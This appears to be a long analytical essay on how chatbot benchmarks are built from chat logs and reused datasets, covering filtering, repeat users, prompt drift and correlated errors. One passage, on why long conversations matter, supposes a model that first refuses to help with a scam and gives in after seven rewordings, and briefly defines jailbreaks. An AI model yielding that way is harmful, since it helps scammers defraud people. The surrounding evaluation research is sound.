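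*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applies the categories of Chatterji and colleagues to 37,845 conversations in WildChat-4.8M from Australian addresses. It then compares the results with the worldwide Signals figures.

| | WildChat, Australia | Signals, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all use** | | |
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants the model to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
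| User wants information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| **Share of work use** | | |
| Writing | 38.32% | 39.64% |
| Seeking information | 21.18% | 11.42% |
| Technical help | 14.20% | 13.82% |
| **Share of non-work use** | | |
| Self-expression | 40.73% | 10.98% |
| Practical guidance | 7.74% | 31.27% |

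Technical help, which includes programming, makes up almost the same share of work use in both columns, and only a slightly larger share of all use in the Australian data. In this sample at least, WildChat's ties to the IT community didn't make coding requests much more common.

The shortage of practical guidance seems to matter more for an alignment benchmark, whether it measures helpfulness or safety. This category covers how-to advice, tutoring, and questions about health and fitness, where a bad answer can do real harm. If a model failed on 6% of these requests and 2% of all others, its overall failure rate would be 3.2% with the Signals mix but only 2.6% with the Australian WildChat mix.

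The largest contrast outside work is in self-expression, at 40.73% against 10.98%. This comparison mixes differences in country and source, because it sets Australians using a free chatbot on Hugging Face against ChatGPT users worldwide. Signals figures for Australia alone, or a worldwide WildChat sample with the same labels, would help separate the two.

Ma and colleagues also labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and found work shares of 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. All are higher than the 37.3% in Signals, which suggests that WildChat attracts more work use than ChatGPT does. But the countries also differ greatly, so the source can't be the whole explanation. They labelled these samples only for work, so the self-expression gap remains unresolved.

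The labels add some uncertainty. "Work" here includes academic and other productivity-oriented requests, so a student's essay can count. "Self-expression" includes greetings, games and role play as well as personal reflection, so the 40.73% covers more than personal disclosure. A language model assigned the labels using instructions from the earlier ChatGPT study, and Ma and colleagues did not check its labels for work, topic and intent by hand. They present the comparison as descriptive and don't claim that the sample represents Australia. The mix of languages is another reason for caution. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations and Chinese for 5.7%, although far more Australians speak Chinese. A few heavy users, or people elsewhere who connected through Australian servers, could explain this.

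The mix of uses also depends on the period. Self-expression generally stayed below 10% of the Australian conversations through most of 2023 and 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues interpret this as people using ChatGPT for more purposes as they become familiar with it. But WildChat's traffic also seems to have been unusual around that time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot alongside WildChat-4.8M, found huge late spikes in WildChat's daily conversations and IP addresses. The study used only WildChat data from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity it treats as non-conversational.

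Kireyev's samples changed in a similar way. In a general WildChat sample of GPT-4o conversations, mostly from August to October 2024, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 39% of opening messages above a low risk threshold. In the GPT-4.1 mini sample, from April to July 2025, it scored 82% above that threshold. The threshold is too low to conclude that 82% of the messages were harmful, and the two models may have attracted different users. Still, the rise in self-expression could easily come from a change in the people or bots using one website. The greetings and chitchat in the Australian data fit this explanation, since those conversations averaged 1.05 turns.

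### A few people, many conversations

A log of a million conversations contains less information than a million conversations from different people would. If one person sends 500 versions of the same role-play prompt, the log gains 500 conversations that mostly reflect that person's habits.

WildChat users quickly form habits in how they phrase requests. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that wording from a person's first few sessions was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. Of the 211,414 sessions they studied, all of which began with a request, 59,017 (28%) came from just 2,032 people, each active over at least 15 days and with at least ten sessions.

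Kireyev measured what this repetition does to a statistical estimate. The standard error of an estimate, which determines the width of its confidence interval, normally shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. If the standard error turns out to be k times larger once the calculation allows for repeat users, then n conversations are worth only about

n / k²

independent ones. One of Kireyev's samples has 29,936 conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo from 10,130 users. Allowing for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times larger, so the sample was worth about 29,936 / 6.55², or roughly 700 independent conversations.

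The effective sample of 700 is far smaller than the number of users. The average user in this sample had about three conversations. If everyone had had exactly three, repetition could have reduced the effective sample by a factor of three at most, to about 10,000. It could fall to 700 only if a small number of people with many conversations each strongly influenced the result.

This is an extreme case. The sample contains only conversations whose opening message had a risk score above the low threshold, and the estimate concerns how a refusal affects whether the user writes again. The effective sample size would be different for another quantity estimated from the same conversations. In the largest of these risk-selected samples, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from users who appeared more than once. In the general sample for GPT-4o, 44% did, and allowing for repeat users widened the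 corresponding confidence interval only from 8.5 to 9.9 percentage points. Repeat users may therefore matter little in a random sample of WildChat, but a benchmark maker who selects risky prompts for a safety benchmark may end up with prompts from a few persistent people.

Heavy users produce a large share of the conversations in production traffic as well as in public logs, so they should count for more if the target population is conversations rather than people. But a few thousand heavy users of a free Hugging Face chatbot may have little in common with ChatGPT's heavy users, and even a handful of them can shift the results. Researchers with access to a developer's logs can handle this better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used a stratified sample of Bing Copilot data, drawn separately from groups of users with different numbers of active days. WildChat had far fewer people in the most active groups.

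### How quickly the prompts age

The LMSYS conversations are now more than three years old. Some of ShareGPT is even older, since its conversations were used to train the first Vicuna model, which came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. The original WildChat ends in May 2024, and the extension to July 2025 includes the irregular traffic.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, examined how much prompts changed within the original WildChat. They sorted about 479,000 unique English prompts by date and split them into 12 groups of equal size. They call these groups "months", though each covers however long the site took to collect that many prompts. They compared earlier prompts with later ones using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 when two collections of text have similar distributions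 and close to 0 when they don't. Random splits of the data scored 0.96 on average, while earlier and later prompts scored 0.54. Prompts from groups of users who differed in when they arrived or how often they wrote scored 0.61, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05.

The researchers also tested whether these differences affect models trained on the prompts. They fine-tuned three small open models on WildChat conversations, using 10,000 examples for each version in the time comparison. One version of a model was trained on conversations up to an earlier period, and the other on conversations up to and including the test period. Both answered prompts from the test period, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Across 64 pairs of periods, the version with older data lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied most of the rest. It tended to lose more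 often when the periods were further apart.

This is a modest disadvantage, much smaller than the paper's headline average loss rate of 73%. That average also includes comparisons between user groups and between places, in which the version trained on the wrong group lost 87% or 88% of the time and won no more than about 2%. By the MAUVE score, the user groups were more alike than the time periods, yet their results were far more lopsided. That is hard to explain by differences in the prompts alone, so something else about the comparison may have contributed.

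The experiment tests old training data, not old benchmarks, so its loss rates don't show how much a benchmark's score would drift. The similarity scores are more relevant, because a benchmark drawn from the first few months of WildChat would have contained noticeably different requests from one drawn at the end. It is less clear how much of that difference reflects changes in ordinary use. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and contain more instructions about format, which fits with people learning what the models could do. But one of their later examples is a long template for generating Midjourney prompts, the same kind of request that formed its own group in *WildVis*. A new community of users arriving with a shared template would also make the log look as if people in general had changed.

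New models also change how people ask. Zhu and colleagues found that when WildChat users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they went back to trying new ways to phrase their requests. Conversations with GPT-3.5 therefore partly reflect what people believed it could handle, and they leave out any requests people had given up on making, such as fixing a long program.

### Why the better logs stay closed

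The obvious remedy would be for OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers to publish a random sample of their users' conversations. They don't, partly for commercial reasons. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the companies often withheld users' queries because of competition and because they regarded the data as proprietary.

Privacy is probably the harder obstacle. People paste in medical results, CVs and messages from friends who never agreed to have them shared. Removing names and phone numbers often isn't enough, since a detailed account of a quarrel in a six-person office can identify the writer to anyone who works there. Protecting people more thoroughly means deleting whole conversations, as the LMSYS team tried to do with those that contained personal information. This skews the mix of topics in the sample, because requests for help with a CV or a letter to a landlord are more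 likely to contain personal information than requests for a sorting algorithm.

If OpenAI published conversations only from users who agreed, the sample would come from a much broader population than WildChat's, but it would still be self-selected. Users who agree also may not expect every use of their conversations. Kireyev notes that WildChat and LMSYS users agreed to publication without specifically expecting the kind of research in *RAW*, so he reports almost entirely aggregate results.

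Researchers with private access can partly make up for this by repeating their work on public data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* repeats its analyses of Bing Copilot logs, which could not be released, on WildChat so that others can check them. Developers can also publish totals, as OpenAI does with Signals. These totals show that practical guidance makes up 28.8% of ChatGPT use, but a benchmark maker still has to find actual requests for guidance elsewhere.

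## What is lost when chat logs are filtered and scored?

Raw chat logs are hard to use as a benchmark because they are full of greetings, fragments and copies of the same request, and grading an answer to every message would be expensive. WildBench, AlignBench and Arena-Hard all draw on requests that people made to chatbots, and each keeps only a small part of its source data. They measure alignment in the sense of helpfulness, and their developers built them to rank capable models. Most of the filters suit that purpose, but they also remove much of the evidence needed to support claims about safety or ordinary use.

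### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) started with WildChat's million conversations. It removed queries of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), conversations of more than five turns, anything not in English, and toxic conversations. It also discarded queries whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.9 and kept only the last conversation from each device.

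GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated the difficulty of each remaining task, based on the knowledge and reasoning it required. The team dropped tasks that all three models rated "easy" or "very easy", then drew 1,500 of the rest at random, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's. Human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks and checked that the others were challenging and varied, which left 1,024.

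Each step has a sensible reason. A message like "hello" can't show which of two good models is better. Very long queries cost more to run, and some models in the comparison, such as Llama 2, could handle only about 4,000 tokens, including their answer. Conversations beyond five turns tend to cover several topics, according to Lin and colleagues, which makes them hard to grade as one task. The team left out toxic conversations to measure capabilities, not content moderation. Keeping near-duplicates would count one request several times, and the limit of one conversation per device stops a few heavy users from dominating the sample.

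The team doesn't report how much each filter removed, but the statistics in *WildChat* give a rough idea. Only 53% of its turns are in English. Conversations of more than ten turns make up 3.7% of the total, so the five-turn limit removes at least that share. The limit would remove more from a log with longer conversations. *ShareChat* (2025), collected from five chatbot platforms, averages 4.62 turns per conversation, against 2.52 in WildChat. WildChat has about five conversations per IP address. If each address stands for one device, keeping one conversation per device removes about four-fifths of the log.

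Filtering harms representativeness more than shrinking the data does. A random draw of 1,500 tasks still represents the pool it comes from, but filters change the pool. Keeping one conversation per device, for instance, makes the sample represent devices rather than conversations.

Lin and colleagues call WildBench's task distribution "natural" because the shares of its 12 categories, which include coding, creative writing and advice, are similar to those in WildChat. They matched q(x) in the error formula to the log. But they did this after removing the easy tasks, so f(x) is the failure rate on harder requests, as in MixEval-Hard. For example, advice can have the right share of the benchmark even though the simplest advice questions have been removed.

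### Selecting harder questions in AlignBench and Arena-Hard

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains 683 queries in Chinese. Some came from an online chat service, and researchers wrote others to be challenging. Each query had to set a task, be clear and fluent, be hard for most models, and contain nothing unsafe or sensitive. GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGLM and SparkDesk answered the candidate queries, GPT-4 scored the answers, and the team discarded the 50% of queries with the highest average scores.

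AlignBench's difficulty filter is harsher than WildBench's. WildBench keeps a task if even one rater dissents, whereas AlignBench always discards half of its candidates. AlignBench also selects tasks by the quality of actual answers, which somewhat disadvantages the three filtering models when versions of them appear on its leaderboard. MixEval-Hard has a similar problem.

The filter probably affected the mix of topics too. AlignBench's category for advice, recommendations and tutoring has only 38 queries, or 5.6% of the total, although the paper describes such requests as a common use of chatbots. Mathematics and logical reasoning together have 204, or 30%. Even on the queries kept after filtering, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on advice (7.29 out of 10) than on mathematics (5.68), so discarding the best-answered half would tend to remove more advice than mathematics. The paper doesn't give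 the mix before filtering, so it is unclear how much of the imbalance already existed.

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, built Arena-Hard by selecting whole topics from Arena queries, a method described in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Software sorted 200,000 queries into more than 4,000 topics, and an LLM checked each prompt against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose prompts met at least six criteria on average, and drew two prompts at random from each to make 500.

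Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored well under these criteria, while one called "Design Styles and Influences" scored poorly. LMSYS describes the resulting prompts as mostly well-defined technical problems, and Lin and colleagues count over 57% of them as coding and debugging. Taking two prompts from every topic also loses track of how common each topic is, since a topic with thousands of prompts gets the same weight as one with fifty.

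LMSYS had evidence that its criteria were useful for ranking. The team sampled 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7, where the score is the number of criteria a prompt meets, and found that GPT-4 beat Llama-70B more often as the score rose. The developers chose the kind of prompt on which models differ most, so a model's lead on Arena-Hard is likely to be larger than its lead on ordinary requests.

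### How dropping easy requests can reverse a ranking

Suppose that half of a chatbot's traffic is easy and half is hard, and that two models have these invented failure rates:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All traffic | Easy requests dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A fails | 1% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Model B fails | 5% | 7% | 6% | 7% |

Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard. Model A fails on 1% of the easy requests and 9% of the hard ones, while model B fails on 5% and 7%. Over all traffic, A is better, with a failure rate of 5% against B's 6%. A benchmark that drops the easy half makes B look better, because it measures only the failures on hard requests. B might be a strong reasoner that answers a request for a two-line text message with an essay more often than A does.

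The ranking depends on how much of the traffic is easy. Let e be the easy share. A's failure rate is 4 points lower than B's on easy requests and 2 points higher on hard ones, so A is better overall whenever

4e > 2(1 − e)

or, equivalently, whenever easy requests make up more than a third of traffic. If 80% of requests were easy, A would fail 2.6% of the time and B 5.4%, about twice as often. An evaluator who has only the hard half can't work this out, because difficulty filtering has created a coverage gap.

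Filtering also changed model rankings on Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, used a language model to check more than a million Arena prompts against Arena-Hard's seven criteria. About 20% met six or more and were put in a separate "hard" category. The small model Llama-3-8B performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4 across all English prompts, but well below it on the hard ones. Users' votes determined both rankings, so bias in an LLM judge can't explain the change.

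The team suggested that the small model may struggle with complex prompts. That seems right, but if it was level overall and behind on the hard prompts, it was presumably level or ahead on the rest. The prompts outside the hard category included "what is cake" and a request for the opening of a story about a man who travels to the 1930s with an iPhone. Someone who mainly wants short stories would learn more from the ranking that includes easy prompts, and still more from a ranking for creative writing alone.

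Li, Chiang and Dunlap also capped the most repeated prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, at 25 occurrences each, which removed 8.6% of the votes. This makes sense for a leaderboard, where thousands of votes on "hello" would add little, but it also gives little weight to faults that many users would see, such as answering "hello" with a lecture.

### What a safety claim would need

The most obvious loss is that a benchmark with no harmful requests can't measure whether a model refuses them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and call safety a separate and equally important thing to evaluate. AlignBench is easier to misunderstand because it uses the word "alignment". Liu and colleagues say that models scoring near or above 6 show "a relatively excellent level of alignment", but this refers to meeting users' intentions on requests that had already passed a rule against sensitive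 content.

Filters for toxic or sensitive content can also remove messages from people who mean no harm. Someone describing an assault and asking how to report it may use the same words as someone writing abuse. A model can fail the person asking for help by refusing to discuss the assault, and a benchmark without such requests would not detect that failure.

Removing a small category can hide most of the failures. Suppose 2% of requests are sensitive, and a model responds badly to 10% of those and to 0.1% of everything else. Its overall failure rate is

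0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

and about two-thirds of the failures come from the sensitive requests. A benchmark that excludes them would report 0.1%, a third of the true rate, even if it represented the other 98% of traffic perfectly.

Difficulty filters remove some safety-relevant requests that a toxicity filter would let through. WildBench's three raters judged how much knowledge and reasoning a task required. "How can I read my girlfriend's messages without her finding out?" doesn't require much of either, so all three would probably rate it easy. The hard part is deciding whether to help, which they weren't rating. WildBench's minimum length would also exclude "I can't do this any more", which is under ten tokens, though a model's reply to it could matter far more than its reply to a long coding request.

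Long conversations matter for safety because a model that refuses to help with a scam at first might give in after the user has reworded the request seven times. WildBench's limit of five turns would exclude that conversation. AlignBench contains no long-text queries, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Removing near-duplicates can also hide how widespread a problem is. When a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) spreads online, thousands of people may paste it with small changes, but a deduplicated benchmark would contain it at most once.

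Developers should test for harm separately with a benchmark such as HarmBench. But HarmBench is a stress test, so adding it to WildBench doesn't replace the requests that the filters removed. Neither benchmark measures how often a model mishandles the sensitive requests that come up in ordinary use, most of which are probably neither attacks nor difficult tasks.

### Grading a single reply

WildBench keeps some conversation history. For a multi-turn task, the model receives the earlier exchange from the log, including the original chatbot's replies, and writes the next reply. An LLM judge then grades that reply using a checklist of five to ten questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted each checklist from the query, and people reviewed it. For example, one user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist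 for this query includes questions about whether the essay is long enough and has the historical references.

Checklists are a good way to catch a model that ignores instructions. But the tested model never has to continue a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. If it misunderstands the request, no user corrects it, so the judge can't tell whether it would recover.

The checklists also leave out what users said next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* that more than 70% of WildBench's tasks have only one turn, and that its checklists reflect a model's interpretation of the request instead of the user's reaction to the answer. Their benchmark, ExpectBench, takes its criteria from follow-up messages in WildChat. If a user replied "too formal, it's for my sister", the criteria would include an informal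 tone. ExpectBench has 12,000 interactions with 34,876 such criteria. GPT-4o scored highest of the six models tested, averaging 2.72 out of 5.

That low score doesn't mean users were usually dissatisfied. A user who got what they wanted and left has no follow-up message, so the method selects conversations where the first answer lacked something. Some criteria also concern wishes the user hadn't yet mentioned, which a model could only guess. ExpectBench is closer to a stress test for anticipating complaints, but it uses evidence that WildBench discards.

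Without the user's reaction, a judge has to guess what the user wanted, and judges can disagree. LMSYS graded Arena-Hard answers with both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, comparing each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, one version of GPT-4 scored 37.9 and the open model Yi-34B scored 23.1. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the same version of GPT-4 scored 30.6 and Yi-34B scored 46.6.

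In the examples of disagreement the team read, Claude was more lenient than GPT-4 Turbo about small errors. On some coding questions, Claude also preferred the answer that would teach the user more, while GPT-4 Turbo preferred the more practical one. LMSYS thought GPT-4 Turbo's preference was probably closer to the average user's. But a student and a professional programmer could type the same prompt and want different answers, and a stored prompt doesn't show which one wrote it.

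### The Oxford audit

An Oxford team looked for similar gaps across a wider set of benchmarks in May 2026. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, audited 16 benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and WildBench. Two trained coders from outside the team read each benchmark's documentation and scored what it measures on eight dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). The dimensions were whether a benchmark tests a model's ability to

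- clarify vague requests,
- let users steer how it works,
- help users check its answers,
- keep track of earlier turns,
- build a shared understanding with the user,
- share the work of repairing misunderstandings,
- adapt to the particular person, and
- operate in a realistic workflow with rules and oversight.

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for helping users check answers, and 15 scored 0 for steering. For example, a model advising a patient about a potassium supplement could help them check the advice by saying that it assumes healthy kidneys and naming a blood test that would show whether theirs are healthy. None of the 16 benchmarks specifically gives credit for this, although an LLM judge might still give such an answer a higher score.

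Vishwarupe and colleagues also concluded that a benchmark's construction, and not the source of its data, determines what it measures. Four of the benchmarks illustrate this:

| | Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard | WildBench | Rifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying vague requests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared understanding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Repairing misunderstandings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
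| Realistic workflow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four scored 0 on the other three dimensions. Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard use prompts from the same website, but visitors to Chatbot Arena can continue a conversation before they vote. A model that misreads the first message may get a chance to recover, and the vote can reflect that. Arena-Hard keeps one prompt and grades one answer. WildBench has real multi-turn logs but grades single responses, so it gets only partial credit for keeping track of earlier turns. Rifts draws partly on the same WildChat logs as WildBench but scores much higher on clarification because it tests whether a model asks a question or follows up when it should.

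The Arena comparison is the more convincing one because the coders agreed on every score for both of its benchmarks. Three of their eight disagreements were about WildBench, and the lower score became final each time. With the higher scores, WildBench would have totaled 5 points, one more than Chatbot Arena.

The phrase "not the source of its data" is also too strong. The audit records what each benchmark scores, not what its prompts are about, so it couldn't detect a shortage of advice questions. Constructing a benchmark can discard information that a log contains, as happened with Arena-Hard. But requests from people who never used the website are missing from the log itself, so no method of construction can recover them.

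Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether the missing measurements would make a difference. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of system instructions, producing 180 transcripts. One set made the model a plain chatbot. The other three told it to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. Twelve of the prompts left out important details. The remaining three were complete and tested whether the models would ask needless questions. The coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them.

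On the incomplete prompts, telling Claude to help users check answers raised its average score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama scored 1.25 as a plain chatbot and 0.50 when told to help users check, although the differences between its scores were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the same instructions can change one model's behaviour but not another's, so testing a model alone can't show how a product built on it will behave.

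Claude's result supports the first half of that conclusion, since the instructions clearly changed what it did. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret. Each average covers only 12 transcripts, and the paper's illustration, which wasn't part of the blinded test, shows GPT-4o stating its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check its answer when given this kind of instruction. It would be worth repeating the test with more prompts before concluding that such instructions can't change GPT-4o's behavior.

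Vishwarupe and colleagues don't claim that their rubric is neutral or complete. Its dimensions come from research on how people interact with computers, and someone who started from AI safety research, which is concerned with models that exploit flaws in their objectives, would have produced a different audit. They argue that a different audit would add to their findings without overturning them, and that some of their dimensions correspond to safety concerns. For example, people can't supervise a capable system well if its answers are hard to check. They expect their lasting contribution to be the principle that a claim about deployment needs evidence from deployment, whatever the rubric.

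The reply is fair but incomplete. The principle doesn't depend on these eight dimensions, but the objection limits how the scores can be used. SafetyBench, a benchmark designed to test safety, received the same eight scores as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, because none of the dimensions measures whether a benchmark tests for harmful answers.

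## What do benchmarks inherit from the datasets they reuse?

Unlike WildBench and Arena-Hard, which start from conversations, many benchmarks start from older benchmarks, and their developers may never look at a record of real use. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some items from an existing benchmark, including 7.7% that used a single benchmark as their only source.

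The main attraction of reusing old test items is lower cost, since they usually come with answers that someone has already checked. This is why MixEval draws on 18 existing tests. Readers can also compare new scores with published ones. But benchmarks also inherit the purposes and mistakes of the people who first wrote the items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so good results don't predict how a model will cope with larger numbers, where LLMs struggle. Mistakes carry over too, as when MixEval took its disputed answer about Elizabeth Taylor's divorces from MMLU.

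### AlpacaEval and its five sources

AlpacaEval measures alignment as helpfulness. For each of 805 instructions, an LLM judge compares a model's answer with a reference model's, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. According to the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, the dataset is a simplified version of one made for AlpacaFarm, a system for testing training methods cheaply.

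Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had a record of what people typed into a public demo of their Alpaca chatbot, but privacy rules kept them from releasing it. For *AlpacaFarm*, they instead merged five public test sets to imitate those queries: 252 instructions from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna.

Dubois and colleagues then checked how well the merged set imitates the demo, which few benchmark makers do. They picked 200 instructions from the demo and found that 11 systems' win rates on these were closely related to their win rates on the merged set (r² = 0.97). This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The systems ranged from an untuned LLaMA 7B, which won 11% of its comparisons, to GPT-4, which won 79%, and almost any sensible set of questions would rank systems that far apart in roughly the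 right order. The same simulated judges also graded both sets, so any bias they had would appear in both. Dubois and colleagues claim only that the merged set can stand in for "simple demo interactions".

A benchmark merged from five datasets can still lack variety. Lin and colleagues found more than 20 requests for recipes among the 805 instructions, while coding made up 6% and mathematics 3%. Twenty items are 2.5% of the benchmark, so a model with a good recipe template could gain up to 2.5 points from that skill alone, which is more than the difference between some of the training methods in *AlpacaFarm*.

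Other items go out of date. One instruction is a question about whether there are any free SAST tools (software that scans code for security flaws). An answer that was good in 2023 may recommend software that has since been abandoned, and a judge model with equally old training data might still rate it above a more current answer.

### RewardBench

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests these models by giving them a prompt with a better and a worse answer and checking whether the better one scores higher. The benchmark's four main parts contain 2,985 such items, all but 200 of which come from earlier datasets.

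In the "Chat" part, 290 of the 358 items come from AlpacaEval and the rest from MT-Bench. For 100 of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the worse one. Several leading reward models got 97% to 99% of the Chat items right, so their scores on this part hardly differ.

Of the 456 items in the "Chat Hard" part, 319 come from the adversarial sections of LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool LLM judges. The top reward model got 76.8% of this part right, but that is a score on a stress test, like HarmBench, rather than on a sample of ordinary cases.

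Another part, "Prior Sets", reuses older collections of human preferences, including 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on such collections tends to level off at 60% to 70% because the original annotators disagreed. A reward model's preference that differs from the recorded choice may therefore match another annotator's. They gave this part half the weight of the others, partly because of the noise.

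Reused sets can also contain near-copies. RewardBench's 984 coding items are the same 164 problems in six programming languages. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checks for less obvious repetition by comparing the short strings of characters that make up each query. Of its 200 reused queries on harmful topics, 38 were redundant, all from one set of questions about laboratory protocols.

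*FUSE* estimates that a confidence interval which treats the 200 queries as independent should be 1.11 times wider, because only 162 are distinct. That is probably too optimistic. The near-copies form groups, the largest of which has 12 queries, and an average over all 200 counts that one question 12 times. If a model always responded alike to every query in a group, the benchmark would be worth

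200² / Σ m² = 40,000 / 486 ≈ 82

independent queries, where m is the size of each group and a query without copies is a group of one. The interval should then be 1.56 times wider. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, depending on how similarly models treat the copies.

### Merged safety collections

For *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) assembled 21,318 harmful questions to test alignment in the safety sense. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 500 harmful questions and answers, then used it to generate 15,433 of the benchmark's questions. The other 5,885 came from eight earlier sources, but two Anthropic datasets supplied 4,843 of these, or 82%. The remaining six, including AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, supplied about a thousand in total.

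SALAD-Bench removed near-duplicates and then used a reward model to discard questions that seemed harmless. The reward model was trained on another dataset, SafeRLHF, so its annotators' judgments of what counts as harmful indirectly influenced which questions SALAD-Bench kept. Three language models sorted the remaining questions into categories, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94.3% of the labels. This is good evidence that the sorting worked, but not that the questions resemble what users ask.

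Before reusing any items in *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted those in ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories. They found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented, while requests about self-harm were only about a third as common. Even with all ten datasets pooled, many categories had too few usable items, so the team wrote new ones until each category had ten, for a total of 440. Only 26 of these are identical to items in the earlier datasets.

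This is a much better way to reuse old work, and it lets a developer look up how a model handles one kind of request. But because each category has the same number of requests, the overall SORRY-Bench score gives animal-related crimes the same weight as fraud, and there is no reason to think users ask about them equally often.

Without such balancing, the choice of benchmark partly determines which harms a model is tested for. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five public safety benchmarks in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* and found that one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm.

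### Following one source

The question "How do you get water in the desert?" shows how one item can be reused in several datasets. A copy of AlpacaEval's dataset on Hugging Face labels it as coming from Anthropic's helpfulness data. AlpacaFarm took it from that data, and AlpacaEval took it from AlpacaFarm. RewardBench then drew 290 items from AlpacaEval and separately included comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness test set, so it may contain the question twice.

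The rest of Anthropic's data has spread in the same way. *HELM Instruct*, a benchmark from Stanford (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), introduces its method with an instruction from that data. Stanford NLP also hosts result files from the same month labelled Koala, Open Assistant and Self-Instruct, three more of AlpacaEval's five sources.

| Benchmark | Material from Anthropic's data |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 129 of 805 instructions |
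| RewardBench | 6,192 comparisons in Prior Sets, plus any that came through AlpacaEval |
| SALAD-Bench | 4,843 of 21,318 questions |
| HELM Instruct | At least some instructions |

Doing well on both AlpacaEval and HELM Instruct is stronger evidence about a model than doing well on only one, since the graders and scoring rules differ, but it is weaker evidence than doing well on two independent benchmarks.

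### When related benchmarks agree

Two benchmarks that share a source can easily be wrong in the same way. Agreement between them therefore adds less confidence than agreement between unrelated benchmarks, which are unlikely to have the same errors.

In the invented example from the first section, the benchmark's mix of requests made model A look better than model B, although A was worse in real use. Suppose two teams each draw thousands of items from that benchmark's source, with no item in common. Both will wrongly report that A is better, with almost identical scores.

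Shared items also cause a smaller, separate problem, because they make the benchmarks' sampling errors correlated. If two benchmarks have n items each and k in common, the correlation between their sampling errors is k/n. Averaging the two scores halves the sampling variance if the benchmarks share no items, but reduces it by only a quarter if they share half.

The overlap has to be worked out case by case, and is sometimes minor. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tests ways of using LLM judges on several benchmarks, including RewardBench and MT-Bench. RewardBench contains 105 items from MT-Bench, but they carry only about 7% of the weight in its score because the score averages four categories. The two results are therefore mostly separate, at least in terms of shared items.

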